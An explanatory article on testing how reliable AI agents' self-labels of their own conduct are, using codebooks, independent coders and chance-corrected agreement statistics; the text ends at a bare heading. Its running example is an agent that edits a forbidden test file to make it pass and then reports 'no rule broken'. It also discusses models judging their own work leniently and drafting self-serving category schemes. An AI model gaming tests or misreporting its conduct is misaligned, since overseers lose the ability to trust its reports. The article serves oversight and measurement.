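# Checking the labels that language models give their own behavior

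## What it means for a model to label its own behavior reliably

Language models are AI systems that write text and code in response to instructions. Many now work as agents, running commands, editing files and operating other software over many steps until they finish a task. Developers often have the model end a task by assigning what it did to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "task completed" or "rule broken". A category that a model assigns to its own output or action is a *self-label*. People who oversee agents count these labels and act on them, often without checking the work itself, so they need a way to find out how reliable the labels are.

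The difficulty predates language models and arises in content analysis, the branch of social science in which people turn newspaper articles, speeches and broadcasts into countable data by assigning them to categories. A person or model that does this is a *coder*. The *category scheme* is the fixed list of allowed labels, and the *codebook* is the set of written definitions, rules and examples for applying it. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes the basic worry that the data may reflect only the quirks of whoever did the coding, rather than properties of the material on which other people could also agree. Self-labels add a complication because the coder also produced the material it is coding.

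### Forms of self-label

Some agents label their work a success or a failure when they finish. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and shopping, the agent enters "success" or "fail" in a database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares that entry with what the agent changed in the apps. Other self-labels cover each instruction separately. OpenAI trains models to add a "confession" after an answer, which lists what the answer should have achieved and marks each item "fully complied" or "did not comply" (Barak, Wu and colleagues, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, 2026). A model can also classify a single output, for instance by approving or rejecting a code change it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often use such verdicts to decide whether an action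 goes ahead.

A field can look like a self-label even though the model didn't write it. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation gives a fixed list of states for an agent's task, including completed, failed, canceled, rejected and waiting for input. The software around a model can set such a state without any judgment from the model, for example when a process stops without an error. Anyone testing a self-label should first find out which component wrote it.

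### What 6% could mean

Suppose a coding agent finishes 10,000 tasks for a software company and labels its conduct on each, marking 600 of them (6%) as "rule broken". How accurately does that 6% reflect how often the agent broke a rule?

That depends on the share of tasks that really involved a broken rule (the *prevalence*), the share of those tasks that the labels caught (the *sensitivity*), and how many marks were false alarms. The total of 600 doesn't determine any of these, since all three rows below produce it.

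| Labels | Tasks with a broken rule | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced errors | 600 (6%) | 300 | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Too few marks | 1,500 (15%) | 570 | 930 | 30 | 38% |
| Too many marks | 200 (2%) | 190 | 10 | 410 | 95% |

The best row for the company depends on what it wants from the labels. If it wants to send suspicious tasks to a person, missed cases are worse than false alarms, because nobody looks at an unmarked task, while a false alarm only takes up some of the reviewer's time. Labels with too many marks are then better, since a reviewer who opens the 600 tasks will see 190 of the 200 that matter. With too few marks, almost every mark is right, but 930 broken rules go unseen. OpenAI sorts sessions for review in roughly this way, though it uses a monitor that grades its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor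 covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and that about 1,000 of them raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff. False alarms also matter at that scale, because if the monitor had flagged one session in a hundred, staff would have had hundreds of thousands to read.

If the company only wants to know how often its agent breaks rules, individual labels can be wrong as long as misses and false alarms are equal in number. The balanced row gives exactly the right rate, although half its marks are wrong, because its 300 misses cancel its 300 false alarms. But the labels that worked well for the reviewer overstate the true rate threefold.

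A count is also only useful if it covers a suitable set of cases. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and categorized each by mechanism and outcome. They intend the registry for finding cases and warn against using it to estimate failure rates, since nobody knows how many agent runs there were or how many failures went undisclosed. Better labels would not solve this problem. The software company doesn't have it, because its records cover all 10,000 tasks.

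The third use is comparing two models, or two versions of one. Labels with many errors can still rank the two correctly, provided they are wrong in the same way for both. Suppose the company replaces its agent and the share of tasks labeled "rule broken" falls from 6% to about 3%. In the balanced row, the old agent raised false alarms on 300 of the 9,400 clean tasks. A new agent with the same error rates that never breaks a rule would still mark about 320 tasks. A new agent that breaks rules as often as the old one, raises the same 300 false alarms and marks none of its real violations would mark 300. The dashboard would show about 3% in either case, so the company couldn't tell from the drop alone whether the new agent breaks fewer rules.

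Anthropic (2026), which develops Claude, has Claude read anonymized conversations between Claude and its users and judge, among other things, whether Claude succeeded at the task. The company wanted "directional accuracy" from these labels, meaning that a group of conversations with a higher score should actually rank higher on what is being measured, even if the score itself is inaccurate. This standard is reasonable for comparing kinds of task but poor for quoting a success rate. Anthropic also changed the labeling model between two reports for some older categories, which track how people work with Claude. It notes that different models can classify the same material differently, though the differences are usually modest.

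OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charts how often agents succeeded at its researchers' tasks from January to July. It uses outcome labels from a classifier and leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This avoids guesswork, but the success rate then describes only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. If that group of tasks changes from month to month, the rate can change without any change in the agents.

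### Four questions about one label

In one of the 10,000 tasks, the company told the agent to fix a bug and to leave the test files alone (tests are small programs that check whether the code works). The agent edited a test so that it would pass, and then labeled its conduct "no rule broken".

One test of a label is whether the agent would give it again, which Krippendorff calls *stability* in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*. If the company asks the question ten times and gets "no rule broken" each time, stability is perfect, but the list of changed files shows that the label is wrong. Repeating the question exposes an error only if the model does not make it every time. For example, Advani found that two of the agent designs tested on AppWorld write "success" whenever they finish, whatever the outcome. Advani left both designs out of the analysis because an entry that never varies carries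 no information about whether the task succeeded.

A separate question is whether other coders would choose the same label, which Krippendorff calls *replicability*. Testing it requires *independent coders*, who did not produce the behavior and cannot see the self-label or one another's labels. They should follow the same written instructions and not discuss the cases, because discussion raises agreement without making the coding easier for a new group to repeat. Independence is easy to lose. In the incident registry, a second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues published no agreement figure.

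The raw percentage of matching labels is not very useful because it can be high by chance. Two coders who each marked a random 6% of the company's tasks as breaking a rule would agree on about 89% of the tasks, nearly always on "no rule broken". Researchers therefore report *chance-corrected agreement*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category.

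Stability and replicability are both forms of *reliability*, the extent to which repeated or independent coding of the same items gives the same labels. Highly reliable labels can still be wrong. If three independent coders read only the agent's closing summary, and the summary leaves out the edited test, all three will probably write "no rule broken". González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* that coders can share a wrong interpretation. They treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for sound conclusions.

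Checking whether a label is correct requires comparing it with a *reference label*, which may come from a program, a person, a panel or another model. Krippendorff calls the match with a trusted standard *accuracy*. He counts it as a further kind of reliability, but it is worth keeping separate because it alone needs an answer from outside the coding. He ranks evidence of accuracy as the strongest, followed by evidence of replicability and then stability. But trusted standards are rare, and where one covers all the material, nobody needs the coding. If the company could easily establish the truth about all 10,000 tasks, it would have no reason to keep the self-labels. It will have to establish the truth about a sample and draw conclusions from that.

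The last question is *validity*, which is how far a label captures the property it is named for. A label can be correct by the codebook and still lack validity. Suppose the codebook defines "rule broken" as the violation of a written instruction for the task, and an agent copies a customer's password into a public log when its instructions never mentioned passwords. "No rule broken" is the correct label, but a manager who takes the 6% for the rate of misconduct will be wrong about this task and every one like it. "Success" has the same weakness, since code can pass a project's tests and still be unfit to use. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI agents, therefore judged agents' code changes both by running the tests and by asking whether the project could accept the change as it stood.

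### Who else could assign the label

The company does not have to rely on the agent's own account. The table lists the possible labelers, starting with the one closest to the behavior. A "turn" is one message in a conversation.

| Labeler | How it meets the behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, same turn | It writes the label in the response that contains the work |
| The model, later turn | It answers a follow-up question, with the work standing as its own earlier turn |
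| The model, fresh context | It sees the work in a new conversation, as material to judge |
| Another model of the same family | It reads a record of the work, after similar training |
| A model of another family | It reads the same record, after a different developer's training |
| A person | They read the record, often knowing what the company wanted |
| A program | It inspects the files, database entries or other state that the work left behind |

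Khullar and colleagues separate the first three arrangements because the text being judged can be identical in all of them. Only its place in the conversation differs, which changes who appears to have written it. This matters if models judge text more leniently when it appears to be their own.

Confessing in the same conversation also has an advantage. Barak and colleagues note that the model can then draw on all the internal processing behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote out. An outside labeler lacks this access, and so does the same model in a fresh context. They did not yet know how much this access improves confessions.

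The same model in a fresh context is also not an independent coder, because it produced the behavior. Another model from the same family meets the definition, but similar training may well lead it to make similar mistakes, so its agreement with the agent is weaker evidence than agreement from an unrelated coder.

A program is the labeler most independent of the agent, and it checks the facts most directly. The checks in *LegacyWorld* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate older business software, compare files, database rows and application state before and after a run to detect the intended change and any changes nobody asked for. They don't use the agent's own report of success. A check of this kind would quickly settle the case of the edited test.

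A program would not help with a rule such as "ask before making a large change". A person or a model has to read the record and decide what counts as large, and whether a vague message to the user halfway through the task counts as asking. Two careful readers may disagree. So a program can check some of the company's 600 marks outright, but others depend on judgment, and the codebook has to specify how to make that judgment before anyone can call the agent's label right or wrong.

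## Writing the categories and the coding rules

Suppose the company's first draft has the agent end every task with one of four labels: "success", "partial", "error" or "violation". In one task the agent fixes the bug but also edits a test file that the company told it to leave alone. Both "success" and "violation" are true, and the draft has no rule for choosing between them. If the agent broke a rule in 600 of the 10,000 tasks and finished the job in 400 of those, two coders could both follow the draft and report different counts. A coder who uses "violation" only when the job is unfinished would report 200 violations, while one who uses it whenever a rule is broken would report 600.

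### One question for each variable

The draft combines two questions but allows only one answer. Krippendorff avoids this by requiring each variable to cover a single "semantic domain", a set of concepts of one kind, such as colors or test results, that is logically independent of the other variables. Within a domain, the codes should be mutually exclusive, so that choosing one rules out the rest, and exhaustive, so that every case has a code. If coders repeatedly give the same item two codes from one domain, either they are careless or unsure, or the instructions are ambiguous.

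The company therefore needs two variables.

| Variable | Question | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Did the agent deliver what the task asked for? | completed, partly completed, not completed, other, cannot tell |
| Conduct | Did the agent break a rule along the way? | rule broken, no rule broken, cannot tell |

The categories no longer include "error", because it could mean a failed task, a crash or a mistake that the agent corrected. The task with the edited test file now has two labels, "completed" and "rule broken", and the company can count tasks by either one.

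Researchers who label agents' failures split their variables in much the same way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzes 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, records the symptom, cause, outcome and resolution of each problem separately. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), coders decide whether the evidence shows a genuine failure before they label its type or source. Extra variables do add work. *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis* (Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues, 2025), a guide that builds on the textbooks of Krippendorff and Neuendorf, advises researchers to repeat and document the whole procedure for each variable.

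### The unit and the leftover cases

A codebook also has to define the unit that receives a label. An agent may take 200 actions in one task and break the same rule in three of them. That counts as one violation if the unit is the task and three if it is the action. The company's 6% is a share of tasks, so each task needs one label, and the codebook has to define where a task ends. For example, it should specify whether a developer's reply of "now undo that" opens a new task.

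Some tasks will fit none of the main labels. If the coder knows what happened but no label describes it, as when the company withdraws a task halfway through, the label should be "other". Many such cases mean that the scheme needs a new category. If the coder doesn't know what happened because the log of file changes is missing, the label should be "cannot tell". Better logging would reduce these cases. The conduct labels don't need "other", since the agent either broke a rule or did not, but they do need "cannot tell". Without it, a coder with half a log will probably write "no rule broken", and missing evidence will be counted as good behavior.

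A leftover category needs a definition that says what belongs in it. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, tested two published political-science codebooks with language models as coders. One codebook sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types and reserves "Other" for events that don't fit the rest. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly labeled only 42% of the reports that belonged under "Other" and called another 30% assassinations. Tai and Li rewrote the entry so that "Other" applies when the report is too thin to identify the perpetrator and target, or when the event falls outside every named type. They also limited "assassination" to reports that indicate someone singled out the victim. On fresh reports, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases that a coder finds with the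 share of its labels that are correct.) The new entry still puts thin evidence and unlisted events under one label, which in the company's scheme would hide whether the logs or the categories need fixing.

### What a coder can see

"Tried to hide a mistake" is a poor label because the coder has to guess what the agent was trying to do. "The final message does not mention the edited test" is a better label for the same episode because anyone with the record can check it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, two people chose exactly the same label 78% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time for the cause of a problem and 71% for the severity of the damage. The model that labeled the full set was also least accurate on these two variables, which both require the coder to infer something that the session may not show.

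Managers will still want to know whether a violation was deliberate. Under the codebook, coders can record facts that bear on this, such as whether the agent had opened the file containing the rule, and leave readers of the results to judge intent.

### A full entry for "rule broken"

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes a standard layout that both people and models can read, with a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs and what does not, and examples of each. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds "near-hits" and "near-misses", which mark the two sides of a boundary. An entry for the company could read as follows.

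| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | rule broken |
| Unit | One task, from the first instruction to the agent's final message. A later request is a new task. |
| Definition | The agent did something that a written rule for the task forbade, or skipped something that a written rule required. A rule is an instruction about how to do the work. The result that the task asks for is not a rule. |
| Include | Violations that the agent later reversed or reported. Violations that improved the result. Forbidden changes that came about as a side effect of the agent's commands. |
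| Exclude | Poor or unfinished work, which belongs under outcome. Harm that no written rule covers, which goes in the comment field. |
| Clear example | The rule is to leave the test files alone. The agent edits a test so that it passes. |
| Near-hit | The agent edits a test file and restores it before finishing. |
| Near-miss | The agent copies a test into a scratch folder and edits the copy. |
| "Ask before making a large change" | A change is large if it deletes a file or alters more than 200 lines. Asking means naming the change and waiting for an answer. |
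| Tie-breaks | If two rules conflict, the later one applies. One clear violation is enough, even if evidence about other rules is missing. |
| When to use "cannot tell" | Only when the record lacks the evidence that would settle the matter. For a case that is merely hard, choose the closer label and flag it. |
| Evidence | Quote the rule and the command or changed line that broke it. For "no rule broken", list each rule and the part of the record that you checked. |

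The distinction between a rule and a result matters most. "Fix the bug" is a written instruction too, so without that distinction every failed task would count as a broken rule and the two variables would be mixed together again. The figure of 200 lines is arbitrary, and another company might choose 50, but two coders who count lines will get the same answer. Someone could also argue that an edit the agent reversed did no harm. The entry leaves that argument open but records the company's decision, so that coders don't each make their own.

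### Piloting, revising and freezing

A draft like this will have gaps that appear only when coders apply it to real tasks. The usual procedure is to code a small development set, study the disagreements, revise the draft, and then test it on items not used in the revision. At 6% prevalence, 200 random tasks would contain only about 12 violations, so the company should add tasks that the agent or a program has already flagged.

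When a coder's labels differ from the reference labels, Tai and Li read five to ten of the disagreements and choose among four explanations: the coder misapplied a clear rule, the reference label is wrong, the wording is vague or contradictory, or the concept doesn't settle the case, so someone has to make a new decision. They reword a codebook entry only if the same clause causes the problem in most of those cases. In the Pakistan data, the model often missed government attacks on civilians. But near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels. Tai and Li left that entry unchanged because new wording could only have fitted the inconsistent labels.

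If nobody has made reference labels yet, disagreement among models can help identify which items experts should label. He and colleagues gave six models the first draft of a codebook for tutoring sessions and had them label 6,595 remarks. Experts then labeled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed most and gave their reasons, and a model used those labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook. Models using the rewritten codebook matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, against 57.8% with a version that two experts had refined over six months. The expert labels were still important, since two automatic methods that revised the draft without any made it worse.

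Testing the revised wording on unused items matters because scores on the items used to revise it tend to overstate the improvement. In Tai and Li's Pakistan example, F1 for "Other" rose by 0.17 on the development reports but by only 0.11 on the held-out ones. Even the smaller gain shows only that the model now reproduces the reference labels better. Tai and Li point out that this doesn't show that the new wording captures the concept better.

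After this the codebook should stop changing. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* froze its codebook after a pilot and before the full coding. Krippendorff says analysts should ignore any codes that coders invent along the way, except as suggestions for the next version. If the company rewrites the definition of "rule broken" in the third month, it has to recode the first two months or start a new series. Otherwise a change in the definition will look like a change in the agent.

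### Criteria drift

Freezing the coding rules is difficult because reading cases changes people's idea of what they are looking for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine programmers use a tool that drafts automatic checks for a model's outputs and keeps those that best match the user's grades. The programmers' standards changed as they graded, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Some wanted new criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and some reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any list of extracted names that contained anything other than proper nouns, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to pass those that were mostly proper nouns.

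The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but they discovered those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this, because the criteria were adapting to the outputs being evaluated. For the company, this adaptation biases the standard toward the agent's own habits. A reviewer who has read forty tasks in which the agent edited a test and openly said so may come to regard a disclosed edit as acceptable. A worse agent might have led the same reviewer to a more lenient standard.

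Some drift is real learning. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of it is refinement and how much is overfitting to the outputs that people happened to read, and notes that models that write criteria while reading outputs show the same tendency. Testing on unused items helps to distinguish the two, because a real improvement should still work on tasks that nobody had read. Coders should also relabel their earliest items after the freeze, because they coded those by a different standard.

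### When the coder is a model

People learn a codebook partly by talking about it. Dunivin (2024), in *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, found that a model needed more precise descriptions than human coders, who had also learned from discussions and spoken instructions. Human coders can also agree much less when they have only the written text. Tai and Li's second codebook classifies statements about European summits by who receives credit or blame. Its original team reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders with only the published text reached about 0.43. Krippendorff objects to undocumented training for this reason, and using a model at least ensures that the coder gets only the written instructions, as he requires. But the model won't fix flaws in those instructions. Zupic (2026), in *A Human-Centered Workflow for Using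 Large Language Models in Content Analysis*, compares models to capable but literal research assistants, who will apply a scheme thousands of times without noticing that it contradicts itself.

Small changes in presentation can also alter the labels. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues cite evidence that swapping "classify" for "classification" changes performance. They recommend submitting one text at a time, because accuracy can fall for items in the middle of a batch. All four small models that Halterman and Keith tested in 2024 changed some answers when the categories appeared in a different order. The problem has persisted beyond those models. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that fuller definitions and rules raised accuracy but that answers remained inconsistent under similar changes.

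Models may also overuse the broadest category. Using the summit codebook, Llama labeled 70 statements "Descriptive", the category for statements that assign no credit or blame, and 29 of them belonged in other categories. This was partly the codebook's fault, because one passage assigned every "must" or "should" statement to "Descriptive" while another allowed such statements to claim credit. Removing the conflict improved Llama's labeling of the other categories. A later revision, based on the errors of Google's Gemma model, improved Gemma's labels for shared credit but made Llama's worse, so the company should test its codebook on the model that will use it. In the company's scheme, "Partly completed" is the label to check for overuse, because a model could easily apply it to any doubtful task.

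A model may also ignore the definition and label by what it already associates with the term, which is harder to detect. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, shuffled a codebook on protests so that each label carried another label's definition. Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definition in 11% of cases and kept to the original meaning in 56%. Further training on human-labeled examples strengthened the original meanings and did not reliably make models more responsive to definitions. Stronger models may do better, and real codebooks aren't shuffled, but they do give words special meanings. Halterman and Keith note that one protest dataset counts rallies in support of a cause while another excludes them. Their *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) describes a codebook definition as a new meaning that its writer assigns to a word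 that already has one.

A model that takes the label "rule broken" in its everyday sense will apply it to the task in which the agent copied a customer's password into a public log, although no written rule covered passwords. A name closer to the definition, such as "written rule broken", should help more than replacing the name with a number. Hila and Hauser (2025) found in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* that ChatGPT did much worse with numbers than with names. A model's confidence doesn't show that it is using the right definition, because models also apply wrong definitions confidently, as Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) report in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*.

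Halterman and Keith tested whether models follow the rules in a codebook. They added a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into the documents. A model that follows the rules should drop the label only when both additions are present. The models they tried did poorly. The company could run the same test on its own coder in an afternoon.

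Requiring quotations makes errors easier to find, and Kravets-Meinke and colleagues report a study in which it also raised reliability. In *CooperBench* (2026), which studies why coding agents fail to work together, a model had to support each failure label with short quotations from the record, and human experts independently chose the same label in 48 of 50 cases. A program can confirm that a quotation occurs in the record, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the label. It is easier to show with quotations that something happened than that nothing did, so the company's entry asks for a list of checked rules with every "no rule broken".

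### Sixty models under pressure

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) applied most of this procedure to models' own behavior. It tested 60 models from 13 developers in scripted scenes where a user makes a demand and repeats it over four turns. One user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, another wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, and a third wants encouragement to quit work and trade stocks. For each conversation, coders recorded whether the model held its position or folded, then described how with one or more of 17 "manner codes", such as "held and warned" or "folded and apologized".

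Parikh read 40 conversations and wrote 97 provisional codes, then grouped them into a first codebook. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI applied it to every conversation, quoting the text verbatim for each code they assigned. Parikh used their disagreements to revise the codebook once, dropping one code, splitting another and tightening the weakest definition, and then froze the text. The revision allowed for criteria drift, and the freeze prevented any more. Six more scenes, written after the freeze, served as a replication.

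Newer models folded less often. The rank correlation between a model's capability and its rate of folding was −0.64 in the first scenes and −0.69 in the new ones. How a model held or folded depended more on its developer. Six of the 17 manner codes differed reliably between developers, and four of these differed again in the replication. Anthropic's models, for instance, more often named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered an alternative.

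These findings depend on how the codebook defines folding. A model counts as folding if it gives up its position in any turn, even by taking back a warning. In one scene, a nursing student plans to drop out in the last semester to run an online shop. Models folded in 83% of these conversations, but in most of them they had only withdrawn or apologized for their warnings without endorsing the plan. Many people would find that response reasonable. Parikh recounted the scenes about bad plans, counting only endorsements as folds, and the correlation with capability stayed at −0.67 in both sets. The company could recount its violations without the edits that the agent reversed, to see whether its conclusions still hold.

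The codebook brought the models' labels closer to Parikh's. On 198 conversations that had supplied none of its examples, the six models agreed with Parikh on "held" or "folded" at κ 0.84 to 0.91 (κ measures agreement corrected for chance). With an earlier set of rules, they reached only 0.68 to 0.81. Since Parikh wrote the codebook and also supplied the reference labels, this shows that the text conveys its author's reading well. It does not show that other people share that reading, and on the manner codes they often did not. When Parikh and two student assistants each coded the same 50 conversations, their agreement on those codes was 0.46, compared with 0.66 among the six models.

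These averages hide large differences between codes. The table shows each person's agreement (κ) with the models' joint label, which includes a code if at least three of the six models chose it. The last column uses Parikh's labels after a review that took the models' marks into account.

| Manner code | Conversations with the code | Parikh, first pass | Student 1 | Student 2 | Parikh, after review |
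|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| folded and conceded | 6 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| held and warned | 15 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| held and cited itself | 8 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| held and explained | 3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

After the review, agreement across the codes ranged from 0.21 to 0.87. Everyone could recognize a concession. Agreement on "held and explained" was low for all three people, but the code occurred in only three conversations, which is too few to conclude that it is a bad code. "Held and warned" has the highest score in the last column, but two of the three people had disagreed with the models about it on first reading. The first-pass figures are the useful ones for a codebook's author because they show which entries need work.

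Coders also respond to parts of a codebook that are not meant for them. In an early run, the model coders avoided codes whose notes mentioned low agreement, so Parikh removed those notes from their copy.

### Who should write the scheme

In Parikh's study, models were good at finding categories for a codebook but showed no clear ability to tell which ones would prove reliable. Two model runs read the same 40 conversations without seeing the human codes. One found 15 of the 17 manner categories, and the other, which had a one-sentence description of the study, found all 17. But the second run proposed 34 categories in total, including several that later proved unreliable. Three other models ranked the 17 codes by how consistently two readers would apply them, and their ranking correlated with the observed agreement at only 0.28 (p = 0.29). With only 17 codes, the study could easily have missed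 a moderate ability. The observed agreement was also noisy, since the three people's own code-by-code results correlated with one another at only 0.29 to 0.65.

Having a model write the coding scheme for its own behavior carries a further risk. If the model doesn't notice a kind of misconduct in its own work, it is unlikely to write a category for it, and agreement among coders won't reveal the omission. The model could also draw the category boundaries in its own favor. If the near-hit in the company's entry became a near-miss, coders would stop counting every edit that the agent reversed, and their labels would be just as consistent as before.

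Judging a codebook by how well models agree could make this worse. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a model drafts a set of failure categories and four model annotators try it out. If their average agreement is below 0.75, the system proposes merging, adding or relabeling categories and tries again. Merging "edited a test with permission" and "edited a test without permission" would raise agreement, but the data would no longer show which edits were violations. Parikh rejected a third version of the codebook because it raised agreement among the models without bringing them closer to people's first readings. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) suggests that high agreement among model raters can come from a bias they share.

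None of these studies tested whether a model writes a more lenient scheme when it expects to be judged by that scheme, so this danger is plausible but undemonstrated. The company can still use models to propose categories, as long as people decide which acts count as violations and compare the result with a list they drew up themselves. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), models build codebooks from agents' records, and people audited all 17 model-made categories that matched nothing in a human-made scheme. For self-labels, it matters more to look for human categories missing from the agent's scheme, because a missing category may be one that would have counted against the agent.

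## Measuring agreement between self-labels and independent labels

Once the codebook is frozen, the company can draw 200 of its 10,000 tasks at random and have an independent coder label the agent's conduct on each. Suppose the records are complete, so neither the agent nor the coder needs the label "cannot tell".

| | Coder: rule broken | Coder: no rule broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: rule broken | 8 | 2 | 10 |
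| Agent: no rule broken | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The agent and the coder chose the same label for 186 tasks, so their *percent agreement* is 0.93. But the agent reported only 8 of the 20 violations that the coder found, a sensitivity of 0.40. The coder agreed with 8 of the agent's 10 reports. The standard coefficients of agreement range from 0.50 to 0.92 on this table, so they don't show clearly whether the agreement is good or bad.

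### Correcting for chance

Most of these coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.93, and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe the result as the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders reached. Nobody can observe Aₑ, so each coefficient needs a model of how coders would label if they ignored the tasks.

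*Cohen's κ* (kappa) is based on the agreement expected if the agent and the coder each labeled at random but kept their own rates of using "rule broken", which are 5% of tasks for the agent and 10% for the coder. *Scott's π* (pi) uses their combined rate for both. Together they used "rule broken" for 30 of their 400 labels, so that rate is 7.5%.

*Krippendorff's α* (alpha) is calculated from disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives its general form as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the expected disagreement. With two coders and unordered categories, α is the same as π except for a small correction for sample size. It also works with more coders, missing labels and ordered scales.

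Gwet (2008) proposed *AC1* in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* because κ and π can be low even when coders agree on nearly everything. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, by assuming that coders guess on only some of the tasks and that a guess is equally likely to be either label. The formula assumes less guessing as the split between the two labels becomes more uneven.

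In the next table, p₁ and p₂ are the two coders' own rates (0.05 and 0.10), p is the pooled rate (0.075) and M is the number of labels (400).

| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Value here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.860 | 0.500 |
| π | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.861 | 0.495 |
| α | 1 − [M/(M − 1)] × 2p(1 − p) | 0.861 | 0.497 |
| AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.139 | 0.919 |

Hayes and Krippendorff object to κ because it calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate of using each category. For a given number of matches, two coders who use the categories at different rates get a higher κ than two who use them at the same rates. This matters for self-labels because an agent that marks violations half as often as an independent coder may be lenient, and κ partly compensates for the difference. In this table the effect is only 0.005. Artstein and Poesio also find that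 the choice between κ and π rarely matters much in practice, but they recommend π or α for testing whether other coders could reproduce the labels.

### Why a rare category gives such different answers

The gap between 0.50 and 0.92 exists because violations are rare. If each label had applied to half the tasks, with the same 14 disagreements split evenly between the two kinds of error, percent agreement would still be 0.93 but κ would be 0.86. κ, π and α discount most of the easy matches on the common label, while AC1 discounts few.

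Artstein and Poesio show that when one category is rare, κ and π both come close to the share of one coder's rare labels that the other coder also gave. In the company's table, that share, averaged over the two coders, is 16/30, or 0.53, and π is 0.50. The value of π therefore depends mostly on the 22 tasks that at least one coder marked, and the 178 clean tasks hardly affect it.

Many researchers regard such low values as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, two people checked samples of a system's output and κ fell to 0.000 wherever one of them gave every item the common label. The paper points to percent agreement and AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports κ of 0.00 on an attribute where two raters agreed about 13 of 14 models. (It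 also reports 0.00 where they agreed about all 14. By the formula κ would be 1 there, or undefined if every score was the same, so that zero is probably a placeholder.)

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) reports Gwet's objection that κ and its relatives estimate chance agreement from all the labels, as though coders had assigned every one at random. It also reports the reply from Kraemer and colleagues that no measure can easily show high reliability when the items hardly differ from one another. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and favored AC1 over κ. But it judged them against a coefficient called G, which fixes expected agreement at 0.5 for two categories. G is therefore just percent agreement on another scale, so any coefficient that discounts matches on the common label was bound to do badly against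 it.

An overseer can test an agreement statistic by calculating it for a hypothetical agent that writes "no rule broken" after every task. If the coder finds violations in 20 of 200 tasks, percent agreement is 0.90, κ is 0 and AC1 is 0.89. This agent's labels are useless, but its AC1 is nearly as high as that of the company's real agent.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, found something similar in simulations. When coders applied a label at random to 20% of items, a π-type coefficient averaged about zero and AC1 averaged 0.53. At the 7.5% rate in the company's table, random labeling would give an AC1 of 0.84. The observed 0.92 is about halfway between 0.84 and a perfect 1, so it corresponds to a π of 0.50. AC1's arithmetic is sound, but random labeling doesn't give an AC1 of zero, and a reader who assumes it does will greatly overestimate the agreement.

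Menzner and Leidner don't think one coefficient is right for every purpose, and they advise choosing the main one before seeing the results. They also note that confirming an absence can take real work, as when engineers check an aircraft for each defect on a list. An agent that checks every rule before writing "no rule broken" does similar work. But an agent that writes the same label without checking anything gets the same credit under AC1. The company wants to know whether its agent can tell violations from clean tasks, so α is the better main figure here.

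### Which way the errors run

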